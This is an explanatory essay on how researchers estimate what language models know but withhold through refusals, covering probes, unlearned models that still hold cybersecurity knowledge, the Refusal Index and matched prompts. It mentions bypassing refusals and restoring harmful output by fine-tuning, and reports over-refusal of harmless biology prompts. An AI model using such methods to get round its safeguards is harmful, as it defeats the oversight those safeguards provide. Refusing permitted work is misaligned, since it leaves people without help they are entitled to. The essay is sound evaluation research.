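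The probes predict what a model says when it does answer, which may be false, so none of these results measures hidden accuracy. If a model had learned the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory, a probe might predict its answer perfectly. Shrivastava and Holtzman say that they have no true values to compare with and that many of the attributes are ill-defined. Some of the answers may not be stable beliefs either. The correlations usually rose when the researchers fitted probes to the models' activity on the prompts that bypass refusals. The researchers suggest that the models may have been partly making up numbers to suit the prompt.

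A probe can also succeed by reading something other than the answer. A country's name probably brings up information about its region and climate, which a probe could turn into a good estimate of annual rainfall even if the model had stored no rainfall figures. One check would be whether the probe can still tell apart neighbouring countries with similar climates.

### Ranking an answer without being able to produce it

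Gekhman and colleagues' study of hidden knowledge deals with both problems. They had an answer key, so their probe predicted whether an answer was true. The probe also compared different answers to the same question, so it could not succeed just by recognising an easy question. To stop it from learning the test facts, they made sure that no person or thing in its training questions appeared in the test questions.

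They define hidden knowledge as a gap between two kinds of score. A model has hidden knowledge if some score based on its internal activity ranks right answers above wrong ones more often than every score based on its output. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question to get a realistic set of candidates. One question put to Gemma was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" were right, and there were four wrong candidates, including "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. That gives eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer:

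| Score | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | 8 of 8 |

A probe can rank answers perfectly without assigning high probabilities to the correct ones. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a 47% chance of being right and "Volvo" only 8%, but every wrong answer scored below 8%.

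The average relative gap of 40% between the probe and the best output-based score came from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A smaller experiment on Qwen3-32B, with 200 sampled answers per question, found a gap of 12.5%. That is close to the 14% for the much smaller Llama model, so it is unclear whether the gap is smaller in larger models.

Asking a model whether an answer is correct is a second prompt about the same fact, so it works much like a paired prompt. It was the best output-based score in every comparison, and for Llama it accounted for much of the knowledge that would otherwise have looked hidden. Gekhman and colleagues tried only three output-based scores, although their definition covers all possible ones. A supporter of paired prompts could reasonably argue that a better prompt might close more of the gap.

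It would probably not close all of it. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer first but the model never produced it. In most of these cases (7.2% of all questions), the model gave that answer a probability below 1%. A tester who only read the model's replies would have had almost no chance of finding those facts.

But a probe can find far more knowledge than a model would show in its answers. The three models' most likely answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised this to 23.7%, and adding the right answer to the candidates whenever the model had failed to produce it raised it to 32.0%. If a model refused these questions, its hidden accuracy would be about 21%, because the extra knowledge would not have reached the user even without the refusal. Someone worried about what further training could bring out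 might care more about the 32%.

Gekhman and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound, because a better probe might find more. Probes can miss much of what a model knows, so a probe that finds nothing doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent. For example, probes do not reach high accuracy on models unlearned with a popular method called RMU, even though people can still get those models to reveal the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

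### Unlearned models that still favour the right answer

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), who worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied public models that other developers had put through unlearning to remove knowledge useful for cyberattacks. They changed the format and looked inside the models, and found that most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

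Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports on a study of 23 models that used the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP. On the standard test, the models' scores had dropped towards chance, as their developers intended. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the original model had got right.

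This is itself a comparison of two formats. Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia. In the standard format, the tester compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. In the other, the tester compares the probabilities of "Canberra", "Sydney" and the other names. The model needs the same fact in both formats, but in the standard one it must also match the answer to its letter, and unlearning can disrupt that step. So the figure of 14 models comes from what the models were likely to write, without examining their internal activity. That supports the use of paired comparisons, though this one required access to the models' probabilities.

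It also has the usual weakness of multiple-choice tests, which is that the right answer may come first because it sounds more natural than the others. A tester could check for this by scoring the same answers without the question. A model that ranked the right answer first on just over half of the questions, enough to count as "most", would know about a third of the answers after the standard correction for guessing. The 14 models may have kept much more than that, but the result doesn't guarantee it. The other nine may still have knowledge that neither format brought out.

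Evidence from inside the models strengthens the case. According to Infobae, text about cybersecurity set off unusually strong activity in certain neurons in some models, which disrupted the answer without removing the knowledge. Other models seemed to compute the answer in their middle layers and suppress it in later ones. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons to their earlier state recovered lost answers, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

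Restoring the old neurons probably does not simply put the deleted facts back, because a small group of neurons is unlikely to hold so many facts by itself. A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that making a model get even one fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. *Erase or Hide?* also found that widely used unlearning methods hide knowledge by adding a negative influence on the answer. For reasons like these, Hong, Yu and colleagues argue in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* that testers should look for traces of the knowledge in a model's parameters as well as testing its replies.

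Shone and Dunlap did not test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack. The unlearned Llama models discussed earlier often chose the right letter without being able to explain the answer, and a model that ranks the right answer first may likewise be unable to use it.

Infobae reports that the researchers suggest keeping dangerous information separate from the start of training. Other Anthropic researchers have worked on filtering such material out of the training text and on confining it to parts of the model that developers can switch off. Controlling what a model reads can give a much firmer upper bound on what it knows than testing it can. A model trained only on text from before 1900 cannot have stored the discovery of penicillin in 1928, so no prompt can retrieve it. In practice, filters miss some documents, and a capable model may work out part of what they removed.

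### Who can use these methods

Anyone with enough computing power can train or probe an open model. Outside testers of a commercial model usually see only its replies, and sometimes the probabilities behind them. Developers also have good reason not to share helpful-only versions, which would answer anyone's harmful requests. Outside access may widen a little, as the blogger thezvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has announced it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company. For now, most people have to rely on the developer's own account of these tests.

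How much the lack of access matters depends on the decision. Suppose an outside group uses paired prompts to show that a filter withholds at least 200 correct answers to harmless questions. The developer has reason to fix the filter whether the true number is 200 or 270. But a company that wants to release a model because it seems to lack some dangerous knowledge needs an upper bound on what the model knows, and a low score on the paired prompts does not provide one.

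## Whether refused questions are like the ones the model answers

Testers who can neither train a model nor look inside it have to estimate what it knows about the questions it refused from how it did on the ones it answered. This estimate can be wrong because the answered questions are not a random sample of the test, a problem statisticians call selection bias.

Suppose a geography quiz has 100 easy questions, of which a model would get 90% right, and 100 hard ones, of which it would get 30% right. The model refuses 80 questions. Its scores depend on which 80:

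| Refused questions | Answered-only accuracy | Hidden accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 hard | 80% | 30% |
| 40 easy and 40 hard | 60% | 60% |
| 80 easy | 40% | 90% |

A model that refuses when it is unsure will be close to the first row, so its accuracy on the questions it answers will overstate what it knows. A model that refuses by topic could match any of the three rows. For example, if it refuses questions about disputed borders, the direction of the bias depends on whether those questions are easier or harder for it than the rest.

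The refusal rate is the same in every row, so it does not reveal the bias. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) found the same problem in tests of social bias. The overall scores did not reveal that a fixed number of refusals had been moved to different questions, but question-by-question comparisons with a reference model did.

Twins correct for part of this bias, but the transfer rate will still be too high if refused questions are harder than answered questions with the same twin result.

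### Questions that models decline when unsure

For uncertainty refusals, the evidence is fairly clear that the refused questions are harder than the answered ones. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave short factual questions to 12 versions of four small open models, with instructions to answer only if they were at least 75% likely to be right. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average refusal rate from 20% to 91%.

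The models got 84% of the remaining questions right. When Moon told them never to abstain, they got about 47% of the same 500 questions right on average. These figures imply a hidden accuracy of about 44%, which is 40 points below answered-only accuracy. The estimate is approximate because some answers changed between prompts.

The level of confidence the prompt required also had little effect. With the extra line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the refusal rate by less than one point. So a high refusal rate may reflect the prompt's wording more than the model's uncertainty, and hidden accuracy applies only to the prompt that produced the refusals.

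Training can produce more selective refusals. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained copies of small models with one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The copy trained with no penalty almost never declined, so the researchers could use it to check how hard the other copies' declined questions were. The results for a penalty of one point were:

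| Test | Answered-only accuracy of the copy with a penalty | No-penalty copy, all questions | No-penalty copy, questions the other copy declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 93.3% | 88.5% | 33.6% |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 59.3% | 50.1% | 37.6% |
| MedQA | 56.6% | 52.5% | 36.0% |

The declined questions were harder in every case, though the no-penalty copy still got about a third of them right. Blind guessing would get 25% on the two medical tests. Higher penalties made the models decline more questions, and the additional ones were easier. With a penalty of ten points, the MATH copy declined 878 of 2,538 problems, and the no-penalty copy got 75.2% of those right. A model that refuses many questions therefore probably withholds more correct answers per refusal than one that refuses only the hardest.

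The list of permitted answers can itself cause refusals. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three commercial models logic questions to mark true or false. When they added "Unknown" as an option, the models chose it about 35% of the time. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. The models got about 66% of the declined questions right when asked them again without the extra option.

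Ling and colleagues take this as evidence that the models could answer but declined. A coin toss would get 50%, so after the standard correction for guessing, that is true of about a third of the refused questions. The models were right on about 91% of the questions they had not declined. So they mostly refused harder questions, even though an extra answer option had triggered the refusals.

Large models can also refuse many questions. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a test of Arctic science, ChatGPT Astra had the highest accuracy of eight models but declined 63% of the questions that had a valid answer among the options. It may have known more than the others or declined more of the questions it would have got wrong.

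### How the Refusal Index works

Pan and colleagues calculate the Refusal Index from two passes. In the first, the model may refuse questions, and in the second, it has to answer the ones it refused. From this they know whether the model refused each question at first and whether its eventual answer was wrong.

For question $i$, let $r_i$ be the chance that the model refuses and $w_i$ the chance that it would be wrong if it had to answer. The index is Spearman's rank correlation between the two, which compares the order of the questions on each measure:

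$$\text{Refusal Index} = \operatorname{Corr}\big(\operatorname{rank}(r_i),\ \operatorname{rank}(w_i)\big)$$

The measure is 1 if the questions the model is most likely to refuse are always the ones it is most likely to get wrong. It is 0 if refusals are unrelated to errors, and negative if the model tends to refuse what it knows.

Two passes show only whether the model refused and whether it was wrong, not these chances. Pan and colleagues estimate the correlation from these yes-or-no results using a Gaussian copula, which links two quantities through a pair of correlated bell curves. They assume each question has two unseen scores, $Z_R$ for how strongly it prompts refusal and $Z_W$ for how hard it is. The model refuses if $Z_R$ is above one cutoff and is wrong if $Z_W$ is above another.

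The cutoffs come from the overall refusal rate $r$ and the overall error rate $\mu$ once every question has an answer. The expected share of questions that are both refused and wrong is then

$$p_{11}(\rho) = P\big(Z_R > \Phi^{-1}(1-r),\ Z_W > \Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores and $\Phi^{-1}$ finds the point on a standard bell curve with a given share below it. A higher $\rho$ means that more of the refused questions are wrong. The shares of the other three combinations follow by subtraction. The researchers find the $\rho$ that best fits the four observed counts, then convert it to a rank correlation:

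$$\text{Refusal Index} = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\rho}{2}\right)$$

Suppose a model refuses 600 of 1,200 questions and would get 600 wrong if it answered them all. If refusals were unrelated to errors, about 300 of the refused questions would be wrong. If 400 are wrong instead, $\rho$ is 0.5 and the index is 0.48. The model's answered-only accuracy is 67% and its hidden accuracy is 33%, so the gap can be large even when the index is below 0.5.

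### What the index shows

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on SimpleQA, a set of difficult short factual questions. The index was positive for every model, ranging from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. (The figure for Gemma-3-12B, 0.25, is doubtful, because it lies outside its own published confidence interval.)

Running the calculation backwards from the published figures gives a rough hidden accuracy for each model:

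| Model | Refused | Answered-only accuracy | Refusal Index | Hidden accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 58% | 0.52 | about 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 32% | 0.42 | about 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 36% | 0.28 | about 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41% | 14% | 0.12 | about 10% |

Anyone who assumed that the refused questions were like the answered ones would have greatly overestimated hidden accuracy for the first three models. Even so, Sonnet 4 withheld correct answers to roughly 17% of all the questions, in addition to the 9% or so that it answered correctly. This supports Li's suspicion that refusals explain much of the same model's low score on obscure facts, although that score came from different questions and prompts.

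The study covers five datasets, but it tested only five open models on the four other than SimpleQA. The average index was 0.48 on PreciseWikiQA, a set of questions made from Wikipedia. The other three datasets mainly test how models handle a text supplied with the question. The average was 0.56 when the text supported a false statement, 0.32 when it lacked the answer and 0.24 when it contained contradictory answers. So most of the evidence about stored facts comes from SimpleQA and PreciseWikiQA.

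Pan and colleagues also gave five models four versions of the first prompt, each encouraging a different amount of caution. The index varied by about 9% around its average, compared with 19% for answered-only accuracy. More cautious prompts made the models refuse more often, but hardly improved their choice of what to refuse.

This stability supports the bell-curve model better than the researchers' direct test does. In that test, the bell-curve model fitted the counts better on average than three alternatives. However, once the refusal and error rates are fixed, only one of the four counts can vary freely. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) notes that the overlap between two events then uniquely determines this kind of correlation. A single correlation can therefore match the counts exactly even if the bell curves are unrealistic.

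### Whether telling a model to answer changes its answers

The index also assumes that the second-pass answers are a fair guide to what the model would have said if it had not refused. To check this, Pan and colleagues compared whether answers to the same question were marked right or wrong under two prompts. The marks agreed more than 90% of the time.

However, this check covers only questions that the model answered under both prompts, so it leaves out the refused questions, which are the ones that matter here. High agreement is also likely by chance when most answers are wrong. Qwen3-32B got only 12% of its answered questions right, and two unrelated sets of marks with that accuracy would agree about 79% of the time.

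An estimate of average hidden accuracy can hold even if individual answers change between prompts, as long as the share of right answers stays the same. But these changes can affect finer comparisons. Moon tested whether models declined more correct answers than they would have using their own estimates of whether each answer was true. The average excess was 6.8 percentage points in the main analysis, but 1.3 and 14.8 points in two others that treated changed answers differently.

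### Why the results may not apply to safety refusals

Pan and colleagues caution that their method may not extend to safety refusals. Instructing a model to answer may not stop it from refusing in those cases.

Their scoring counts any refusal in the second pass as a wrong answer. If a model refused every question about explosives in both passes, all of those questions would count as errors, and the index would be close to its maximum even if the model knew every answer. The index would wrongly indicate that the model refuses only what it does not know.

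The little evidence on safety refusals also suggests a different pattern. Epifantsev and colleagues found that Llama's multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP was roughly flat across questions it often, sometimes or never refused, and other models correctly answered at least 81% of the MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused. Refusals can depend on details that have little to do with how hard a question is. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of uneven refusals by Llama 3.1 8B, notes that prompts about North Korea may trigger refusals because of sanctions.

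### Whether the two kinds of refusal share a mechanism

Son and colleagues found that a model's internal activity shifts in similar directions for prompts it should refuse as unanswerable (knowledge refusals) and prompts it should refuse as sensitive (safety refusals). They measured each shift by comparing these prompts with similar ones that the model should answer. The similarity suggests that the two kinds of refusal don't come from entirely separate processes, so testers studying one may need to account for the other.

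A simple classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also correctly classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts, but one trained on knowledge refusals correctly classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts, where guessing would get 50%. Two newer models showed the same asymmetry.

Son and colleagues suggest that a model first selects refusal and then, in its last layers, the reason for it. When they translated the final-layer activity of one Llama model into words, the part shared across refusals favoured "sorry" and "regret", while the part that distinguished safety refusals favoured words such as "legal" and "privacy". Adding either refusal direction to the models' activity made them refuse more harmless prompts, although the effect was weak in Gemma.

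If doubt and caution act through a shared process, they could add up. A model might answer a hard question about cooking and an easy question about poisons, but refuse a hard question about poisons. Its safety refusals would then be more common on difficult questions, and a transfer rate measured on answered questions would be too high. The experiments did not test this.

The knowledge refusals in this study also differ from the ones Pan and colleagues measured. This study's refusals concerned invented or unverifiable things, such as a film character's phone number, so there was no correct answer to withhold. Being unsure about a real fact may involve a different process. Even if the process were identical, that would not show which questions trigger it or how many of the answers the model knew.

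### What would settle the matter

One improvement is to compare questions of similar difficulty. In the worked example with 1,000 questions, the transfer rate was 83.3%, and 300 of the refused questions had a correct twin. Suppose the 480 answered questions with a correct twin include 380 easy ones, with a transfer rate of 90%, and 100 hard ones, with a rate of 58%. If 200 of the 300 refused questions are hard, the tester should expect about 206 of the 300 to be right, not 250. This lowers the estimate of hidden accuracy from 66.7% to about 56%.

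This works only if the model answers some questions at each level of difficulty. If it refuses every hard question, the tester still has to guess the transfer rate for hard questions.

The difficulty ratings should come from models that do not refuse. Otherwise, questions on sensitive subjects would look hard because the raters had declined them. Li's tiers, based on six reference models, are a simple form of rating. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, gives a finer one by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every question together. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) applies a common version, in which

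$$P(\text{model } i \text{ answers question } j \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

A question that is hard for most models may still be easy for the one under test, perhaps because its training included more text on the subject. A closely related model is therefore better for rating a question's difficulty than an unrelated one. The no-penalty copies that Mohamadi and colleagues trained are close to ideal, because they had the same starting point as the copies that learned to decline.

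Researchers can also measure what a model knows before they train it to refuse. Son and colleagues did something similar when preparing models for their main study. They trained one copy of each model to refuse questions it could not answer and another to handle harmful requests safely, then tested both on TriviaQA, a set of harmless trivia questions. Both copies refused more trivia than the original model. Their published scores show what share of the added refusals replaced correct answers:

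| Model | Share expected if refusals fell at random | After knowledge training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76% | 51% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 7% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 59% | 76% |

Knowledge training made all three models refuse mainly the kinds of questions they had been worse at answering. Safety training had no consistent effect. The refusals it added replaced more correct answers than expected in Llama, fewer in Qwen and about as many as expected in Gemma. This fits the idea that safety refusals can cause bias in either direction.

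But these are net changes, and the training may have damaged the models' knowledge as well as making them refuse. MMLU scores fell by about 6 points for Llama and 15 for Gemma after safety training. The test also measured how safety training affected answers to harmless trivia, not which sensitive questions the models refused.

A cleaner experiment would teach a model facts about invented towns, such as their founding years and main industries, and check which ones it had learned. The researchers would then train one copy to refuse when unsure and another to refuse every question about, say, harbours. They would test both copies on harmless, unrelated questions before and after this refusal training to see whether it had caused general damage. They could then run a paired-prompt comparison on each copy and check its estimate of hidden accuracy against what the model knew before it learned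 to refuse. No one appears to have published this experiment, though it would need only a small open model. It could show how far a transfer rate estimated from answered questions differs from the true rate for each kind of refusal.

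## Whether the two prompts need the same knowledge

A transfer rate means little unless the twins need roughly the same knowledge as the originals. Such twins are hardest to write for the questions a model refuses. The model may also refuse a twin that stays close to the original, and a twin changed enough to get an answer may no longer need the same knowledge.

Suppose a model refuses to give the year in which Guy Fawkes tried to blow up Parliament. "In what year was the Gunpowder Plot?" needs the same fact, but the model may also refuse that question because it mentions gunpowder. The model would probably answer "Whose failed plot do people in Britain remember with bonfires every November?", but a model can know that the answer is Guy Fawkes without knowing that the plot was in 1605.

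### How a match fails

Most bad twins are too easy, usually for one of these reasons:

| Problem | Original | Twin | Why the twin is easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier wording | Which novelist was born Mary Ann Evans? | Which novelist, the author of *Middlemarch*, was born Mary Ann Evans? | The model can name George Eliot from the book alone |
| Leaked answer | What metal is the filament in an old-fashioned light bulb? | Why do old-fashioned light bulbs have tungsten filaments? | The question names the metal |
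| Less detail | On what date did people first land on the Moon? | In what year did people first land on the Moon? | The model needs 1969 but not 20 July |
| General fact instead of a specific one | At what temperature does water boil on top of Mount Everest? | Does water boil at a lower temperature on high mountains? | The model needs the rule but not the figure, about 70 °C |

A twin prompt can also be too hard. A tester who wants to avoid the word "poison" might ask which member of the carrot family went into Socrates' last drink. A model that knows Socrates drank hemlock could still get this wrong if it doesn't know that hemlock belongs to the carrot family.

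Calibration can't correct for twin prompts that match the originals less closely on refused questions than on answered ones. This is likely to happen because testers will write twins that differ more from the original when a model keeps refusing.

Suppose a model refuses 100 questions, and the tester writes a close twin for each. The model answers 40 of these twins and refuses the other 60, so the tester writes looser twins for those 60 questions. The model's answers to each kind of twin are right 80% of the time. Suppose also that the tester has other questions where the model answers both the original and the twin. On these, when the model gets a close twin right, it also gets the original right 90% of the time, compared with 50% for looser twins. For simplicity, assume that the model never gets an original right when it gets the twin wrong.

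Applying the 90% rate to all 100 questions gives a hidden accuracy of 72%. Applying each rate to its own kind of twin gives

$$\frac{40 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 + 60 \times 0.8 \times 0.5}{100} = 0.528$$

or about 53%. To measure the 50% rate, the tester has to write looser twins for the answered questions too, even though the model would have answered the close ones.

### What published matched sets hold constant

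Researchers have published several sets of matched prompts, mostly to judge whether models refuse the right things. For example, *BioTIER* (2026) describes FORTRESS, which pairs adversarial prompts with harmless counterparts to score both risk and needless refusals. Prompts paired for that purpose should differ in risk and be alike in other ways, but if the pair is meant to measure knowledge, answering either prompt must require the same fact.

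Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 prompts about computational protein design. The prompts come in 47 bundles of three. Within a bundle, the task stays the same and the protein changes. One prompt concerns a human protein with no known safety problem, another a borderline protein, such as one from an organism that needs strict containment, and another a high-risk one, such as a toxin. (An unrelated benchmark with the same name, *RefusalBench* (2025), tests when models should decline to answer from documents supplied with the question.)

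Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. Weidener and colleagues argue that a high refusal rate is weak evidence of good safety judgement. Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3% of the high-risk prompts, but also 91.5% of the prompts about harmless human proteins. Grok 4.20 refused less often overall but distinguished much better between the two, refusing 81.7% of the high-risk prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones.

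The bundles work well for that comparison, but they can't measure hidden accuracy. Designing a molecule to bind to one protein takes different knowledge from designing one to bind to another. In the sample bundle that Weidener and colleagues print, the prompts also name different software and ask for different binding strengths. They graded whether each reply did the task, not whether its science was right.

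Their results show that the dilemma is a practical problem. The harmless prompt in each bundle keeps the task and changes little besides the protein, yet Claude Opus 4.7 refused it 76.6% of the time and GPT-5.5 57.9%. Changing the task made more difference than changing the protein. The four Claude models tested refused 83.6% of the harmless prompts about designing enzymes, but only 10.1% of those about predicting a protein's structure. To get answers from these models, a tester would have had to switch from design to prediction, but a model can be good at one and bad at the other. Newer models have different safeguards, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

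*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals on 61 routine biology tasks, adapted from published research, with refusals on 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard, usually in an attached data file. The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it work as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often. Combinations that refused more of the routine tasks also tended to refuse more of the hazardous ones (correlation 0.91). The researchers concluded that refusals depend mostly on a request's wording, because the routine tasks contained words such as "pathogen" and the hazardous ones avoided them.

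The routine and hazardous tasks here are matched as groups rather than one to one, so even a perfect score on the routine tasks would not show whether a model could do any particular hazardous task.

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) come closer to keeping the fact the same by using paraphrases. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, they generated five rewordings of each of 2,000 harmless prompts that look risky, then compared every prompt that a model refused with the five most similar prompts that it accepted. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of prompts, but 41% of Mistral's refusals counted as severely inconsistent with accepted prompts, against 0.4% of Qwen's.

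The study does not report how often a model answers one wording of a question and refuses another. Its inconsistency score combines differences in how a model processes the words of two prompts, and the accepted prompts may not be rewordings of the same question as the refused ones. The cohort analysis has a more direct figure. Among rewordings that were close in meaning to the original but shared few words with it, the model refused 9.8% of those that looked risky and 6.4% of those that looked safe. These are only about 18 and 11 refusals, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

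The study's check on meaning was also loose. Anonto and colleagues kept a rewording if it scored at least 0.60 on an automatic measure of similarity to the original. A question about when the *Titanic* sank and one about where it sank could easily score that high, even though they need different facts.

Son and colleagues show how unreliable even small edits can be. After automatic checks, they had 269 sets of prompts that models should refuse and slightly edited versions that models should answer. In 56 of these sets, at least one of six models refused a prompt it should have answered or answered one it should have refused. They dropped those sets, which made sense for a study of refusals. But a tester who dropped every pair with a refused twin would lose the questions that are hardest to measure and might not notice that the remaining ones were unusual.

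| Matched set | What stays the same | What changes | Same fact needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidener and colleagues | Task | Protein and its risk | No |
| Wintermute and colleagues | Broad field | Task and whether it hides a hazard | No |
| Son and colleagues | Topic and sentence structure | Person or thing asked about | No |
| Anonto and colleagues | Intended meaning | Wording | Usually |
| Epifantsev and colleagues | Question | Answer format | Yes, but recognising it may be enough |
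| Pan and colleagues | Question | Instruction to answer | Yes |

The two prompts in the last row also contain different sample answers. In the version that permits refusals, some samples are marked as unanswered. This small difference does not affect which fact the model needs.

### Twins that ask a model to explain or judge

The evidence suggests that a model may be able to explain or judge something without being able to produce it, or the reverse. Explaining and judging are tempting tasks for a twin because models often agree to explain or judge what they refuse to produce.

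Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested this by removing a tiny part of several open models. They first collected harmful replies from versions of the models that no longer refused. For each parameter $W$, they then calculated

$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is lower when the model is more likely to write the harmful reply. If the score is strongly negative, setting that parameter to zero should make the reply less likely. The researchers picked the parameters with the most negative scores, spared any that were important for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero. This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

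They measured four abilities before and after the removal:

| Ability | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Producing harmful replies (0 to 1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Explaining why a request is harmful (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Telling harmful requests from harmless ones | 98.5% → 84% | 99.5% → 89% |
| Answering trivia questions | 68% → 64% | 69% → 65% |

The models almost entirely lost the ability to produce harmful replies but kept most of their ability to explain and detect harm. Detection still got noticeably worse in Llama, which called 32% of harmless requests harmful after the removal, up from 2%. Both models also began to refuse nearly every request for an explanation, so the researchers had to bypass those refusals to get the scores in the table.

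"Explaining" here means explaining why a request is harmful, which may take little knowledge of how to fulfil it. A food inspector can explain why a kitchen is unsafe without knowing how to cook. So the experiment doesn't show that the models could still explain the subject matter itself.

The removed parameters probably did not store the facts. Removing parameters identified from replies about malware also reduced hate speech, which would be odd if they held facts about malware. Training on 30 harmful examples largely restored the models' ability to produce harmful replies, although some of the new replies had the right form but little usable content. Orgad and colleagues conclude that much of the knowledge was still there. If so, a twin prompt that asked for a judgement could fairly indicate what these models had stored and still greatly overestimate their hidden accuracy.

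Few models have been altered in this way, but ordinary models can show a similar gap. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them (*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that fitted it, and then recognised that its lines did not rhyme. The models' definitions were right 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, the models still failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. They also misclassified about 27% of examples. (The paper reports 55% because it doubles the error rate so that random guessing scores 100%.) These models are old, and current ones would probably do much better, but a tester can't assume that the gap has closed.

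Judging an answer can be easier than supplying it, even for a single fact. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, for example that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to confirm the facts before they could state them, and at some points in training they confirmed facts well above chance while stating almost none. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models showed a similar pattern with real basketball scores. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes a related gap between judging an answer and writing a full list of acceptable ones. Testers should therefore also be wary of letting a model write the answer key.

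Asking a model for a judgement may not avoid a refusal. Wintermute and colleagues asked agents either to do each task or to decide whether it should go ahead. OpenAI's filter blocked about 40% of the routine tasks for GPT-5.5 in both cases.

Where possible, a twin should ask for the same kind of output as the original. If the original asks for a bread recipe, the twin should also ask for a recipe, not for an explanation of why dough rises. If the model will only answer twins that ask it to judge an answer, the tester can show it a right answer and a wrong one separately, and give credit only when it accepts the right one and rejects the wrong one. A model that guesses at random will pass a quarter of these twins, and one that always says yes will pass none. The tester still needs to measure how often a model that judges an answer correctly can also produce one, using questions where the model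 does both.

### Checks on the pairs

The most useful check is to give both prompts to models that refuse neither. If the prompts need the same knowledge, these models should score about the same on both. Such models exist even for sensitive subjects, since six of the 19 models that Weidener and colleagues tested refused fewer than 2% of the prompts. A developer can run an even better check with a helpful-only version of the model under test.

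Equal average scores are not enough to show that the originals and their twins need the same knowledge. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 originals right and 70 of the 100 twins. The match is excellent if these are the same 70 questions, but if the model gets only 49 right in both forms, the overlap is no more than we would expect from two unrelated tests. The number of pairs matters too. With 100 pairs, 20 of which the model gets right in only one form, the margin of error on the difference between the two scores is about 9 points, so the twins could be several points easier without the tester noticing.

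The originals also have to be hard enough that models get some wrong. The document-based *RefusalBench* started with 100 questions that all the leading models tested had answered correctly, then altered them. That is sensible for studying the effect of an alteration, but a model that gets every original right can't do better on the twins, so the check would miss a twin that is easier than its original.

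Expert reviewers can find mismatches that don't show up in the scores. They list the facts needed to answer each prompt, ideally without knowing which originals the model refused, then compare the lists. For the Everest question, one list would include the boiling point at the summit and the other only the general rule about altitude. Wintermute and colleagues had 14 experts write their tasks and review one another's work for accuracy, so this much effort is realistic for a specialised test.

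Experts, however, judge what a person would need to know. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who can define a haiku can nearly always recognise one, but this may not be true of a model. The rule of thumb that a twin is fair if anyone who could answer one version could answer the other has the same problem. So expert review should supplement tests of the pairs on models that don't refuse.

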